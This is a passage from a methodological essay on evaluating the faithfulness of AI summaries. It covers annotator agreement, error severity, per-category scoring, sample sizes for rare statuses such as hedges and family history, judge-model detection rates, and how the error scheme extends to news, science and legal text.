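Some disagreements have no single right answer, as in the sentence about the investigator. The adjudicator should then record both readings and accept an output that matches either. Forcing a choice would penalise a model for a reasonable interpretation.

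Testers should report agreement separately for each axis, and separately for the rare values, because a high overall figure can hide disagreement about those.

It also helps to check annotators as they work. Pagnoni and colleagues required a score above 85% on a qualification test, then mixed artificial errors into the real texts to see whether the annotators still caught them.

### Severity

Errors of the same type can differ in seriousness. Changing "possible cold" to "cold" and changing "possible heart failure" to "heart failure" both overstate certainty, but only the second is likely to change the treatment. A list of error types organised by risk, like the one in *CuraView*, can show which types tend to be dangerous but not which individual errors are.

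Two studies record severity separately from error type. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested how AI tools answer journalists' questions about documents, gave each hallucination a category and a degree (mild, moderate or alarming). Only one person did the coding, so the study cannot show how consistent the grades are. Kim, Jeong and colleagues had physicians choose the type and the risk level from separate menus.

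A separate grade also lets testers count "not mentioned" against a model only when the missing fact matters, as they should. A pertinent negative matters, but a normal temperature at a routine visit probably doesn't.

### Scores and sample sizes

Suppose a set of notes contains 1,000 facts, of which 700 are present, 200 absent, 60 possible, 30 past and 10 about a relative. To keep the example simple, each fact has at most one unusual value. The table compares three summarisers, none of which leaves anything out.

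| Summariser | Overall score | Macro average |
|---|---|---|
| states every fact as present | 70% | 20% |
| preserves only the present and absent facts | 90% | 40% |
| gets one in ten wrong in every category | 90% | 90% |

The macro average here is the share of facts preserved in each category, averaged across categories. The second summariser turns every suspicion into a diagnosis and every relative's illness into the patient's, yet its overall score is the same as the third's. The macro average is not enough either, because the third summariser gets 70 present facts wrong, and some of those errors could be dangerous. Reports should always give the score for each category beside both averages.

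Random sampling will not find enough of the rare categories. In the 2007 test of ConText, eight of 1,620 mentions concerned someone other than the patient. At that rate, collecting 100 such cases would take

100 × 1,620 / 8 = 20,250 mentions,

or about 1,125 emergency reports of the length in that study. The next table repeats the calculation for the other statuses.

| Status | Mentions in the 2007 test | Random mentions needed for 100 cases |
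|---|---|---|
| negated | 773 | 210 |
| historical | 98 | 1,650 |
| hypothetical | 40 | 4,050 |
| someone else's | 8 | 20,250 |

Eight cases give only a rough estimate of the rate, so the true number for the last row could be between about 10,000 and 47,000. It would also differ in notes with long family histories.

A hundred cases per category is a reasonable target. If a model gets 80 of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way. If it gets 8 of 10 right, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to compare two models.

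Testers therefore have to search for rare cases and include far more of them than ordinary text contains. The raw total then no longer describes ordinary text, but weighting each category by its usual share corrects this. Suppose a model is tested on 100 facts of each kind, with these results:

| Status | Usual share | Facts preserved | Errors per 1,000 ordinary facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 70% | 98% | 14 |
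| absent | 20% | 95% | 10 |
| possible | 6% | 60% | 24 |
| past | 3% | 70% | 9 |
| a relative's | 1% | 80% | 2 |

The macro average is 80.6%. The estimate for ordinary text is

0.70 × 98 + 0.20 × 95 + 0.06 × 60 + 0.03 × 70 + 0.01 × 80 = 94.1%

The model would make about 59 errors per 1,000 facts, and 24 of them would be lost hedges, although possible facts are only 6% of the total.

The team should also label a random sample of about 1,000 facts to estimate the usual share of each category. It will show whether the search missed cases without an obvious keyword.

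### Whether a general support check is enough

A tester could argue that sorting errors by type is unnecessary, because any statement the source doesn't support is an error. The note says "possible heart failure", so a judge asked whether it supports "she has heart failure" should say no. In principle, the same question would catch all five changed facts in Mrs A's summary. It is also simpler, and FRANK's annotators answered it more consistently than they chose an error type.

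The objection doesn't apply to omissions, since a support check looks only at what the output contains. For changed facts, *Averaging Bias* gives a reason to doubt that checkers do in practice what they should do in principle. It reports a manual check confirming that some sentences people had labelled faithful contained a wrong claim. It also reports that people's labels for whole summaries behaved more like an average over the sentences than like the strict rule that one error makes a summary unfaithful. Under averaging, a summary that loses a "possible" but is otherwise accurate could easily still be labelled faithful.

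The evidence about judge models is weaker. On SHAM-Bench, the prompted model GPT-5-mini at least partly marked 75% of the passages that people had marked as hallucinated. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 passages that GPT-5-mini missed. GPT-5.4 classed 64% as human annotation errors, 14% as overgeneralisation, 11% as unsupported details, 7% as misattribution and 3% as subjective language. Overgeneralisation was the largest group among the misses not classed as annotation errors, at about 40%. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's sorting, and none of its categories is specific to certainty or negation, so these results suggest only that subtle changes of meaning are harder to detect.

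Even a good support check needs a separate score for each type of error to show where it fails. If a judge caught only one in four of the lost hedges in the last example but nine in ten of the other errors, it would catch about 38 of the 59 errors, or 64%. Nobody could tell from that figure that it missed three quarters of the lost hedges. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from a supplied text, makes a similar case for classifying errors by type. In the part on inference, 34.4% of the unfaithful steps were "overreaching claims" and another 34.4% misread an argument.

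Asking annotators to classify errors by type may also make their yes-or-no decisions more reliable. On a sample of 201 sentences, the majority label of the FRANK annotators agreed with an expert's at a kappa of 0.86, whereas an earlier study by Falke and colleagues reached at most 0.74. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to their definitions of the error types, though they also trained their annotators carefully.

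A tester can therefore probably keep a general support check, but the assertion errors need their own test items and detection rates. If a judge catches lost hedges as often as it catches invented diagnoses, the tester can trust its overall score more.

### News, science and law

For news, the scheme needs a sixth axis that records which source makes each claim. Clinical notes sometimes need it too, as when a scribe records a patient's account as the doctor's observation, but news reports can put one source inside another. Saurí and Pustejovsky give the example "Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy". The economy was fine according to the leaders but not according to the newspaper, and the journalist reporting this takes no position. A summary saying that Russia's economy was fine would match only the leaders' view, and a single polarity label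 could not show whose view it was.

FactBank solves this by labelling the event once for each source. Annotators first found the words that introduce a source, such as "said" (kappa 0.88), and then chose the source from a list of candidates (0.95). With agreement this high, a sixth axis looks practical. The verb also matters, because "The clients knew that his father had been killed" commits the writer to the death, while the same sentence with "said" does not. A summariser can therefore overstate a claim by changing "said" to "knew", even if it removes no hedge.

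People quoted in a text may also change their minds. Saurí and Pustejovsky quote reports that Colin Powell denied in 2001 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and defended the opposite position in 2004. Their full model therefore records who held a view, what it was and when they held it, although the program they built leaves out the time. A faithfulness test would need all three for such reports. The rule that the last statement replaces earlier ones would be wrong here, because the reports are about the change.

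Annotators of news also have to decide how much to infer. *Did It Happen?* extends FactBank with labels that take context into account, and finds that context and world knowledge strongly affect whether readers believe an event happened. Readers may well believe a police statement and doubt a rumour. A faithfulness test should still go by the text's wording, since a summary that keeps the attribution lets its readers judge for themselves.

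The scheme fits scientific text well, where the certainty axis matters most. The person axis records the group a finding applies to, such as mice or patients over 65, and the condition axis can record the dose or experimental setting. If a study finds that a drug "may reduce" tumours in mice at a high dose, the summary "the drug reduces tumours" is wrong on all three axes.

The scheme fits legal text less well. The axis for who says so would separate a claimant's allegation from a court's finding, and annotators would use the condition axis often, because contracts are full of "unless" and "provided that". But legal documents also state what people must, may or must not do, and no axis covers this. "The tenant may sublet the flat" gives permission and expresses no doubt. Saurí and Pustejovsky note that English words such as "may" can have either meaning, but they set the problem aside. A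 test for legal summaries would need another axis for duties and permissions, and new evidence on how well annotators agree on it.

Irony doesn't fit any axis. If a columnist writes "The minister's brilliant plan has now failed three times", a summary that calls the plan brilliant matches the source on polarity, certainty, time, person and condition. The guidelines could tell annotators to label the intended meaning, but no cue marks the irony, so they would have to rely on their own judgement. Clinical research offers little help, since doctors rarely write ironically in a patient's record.
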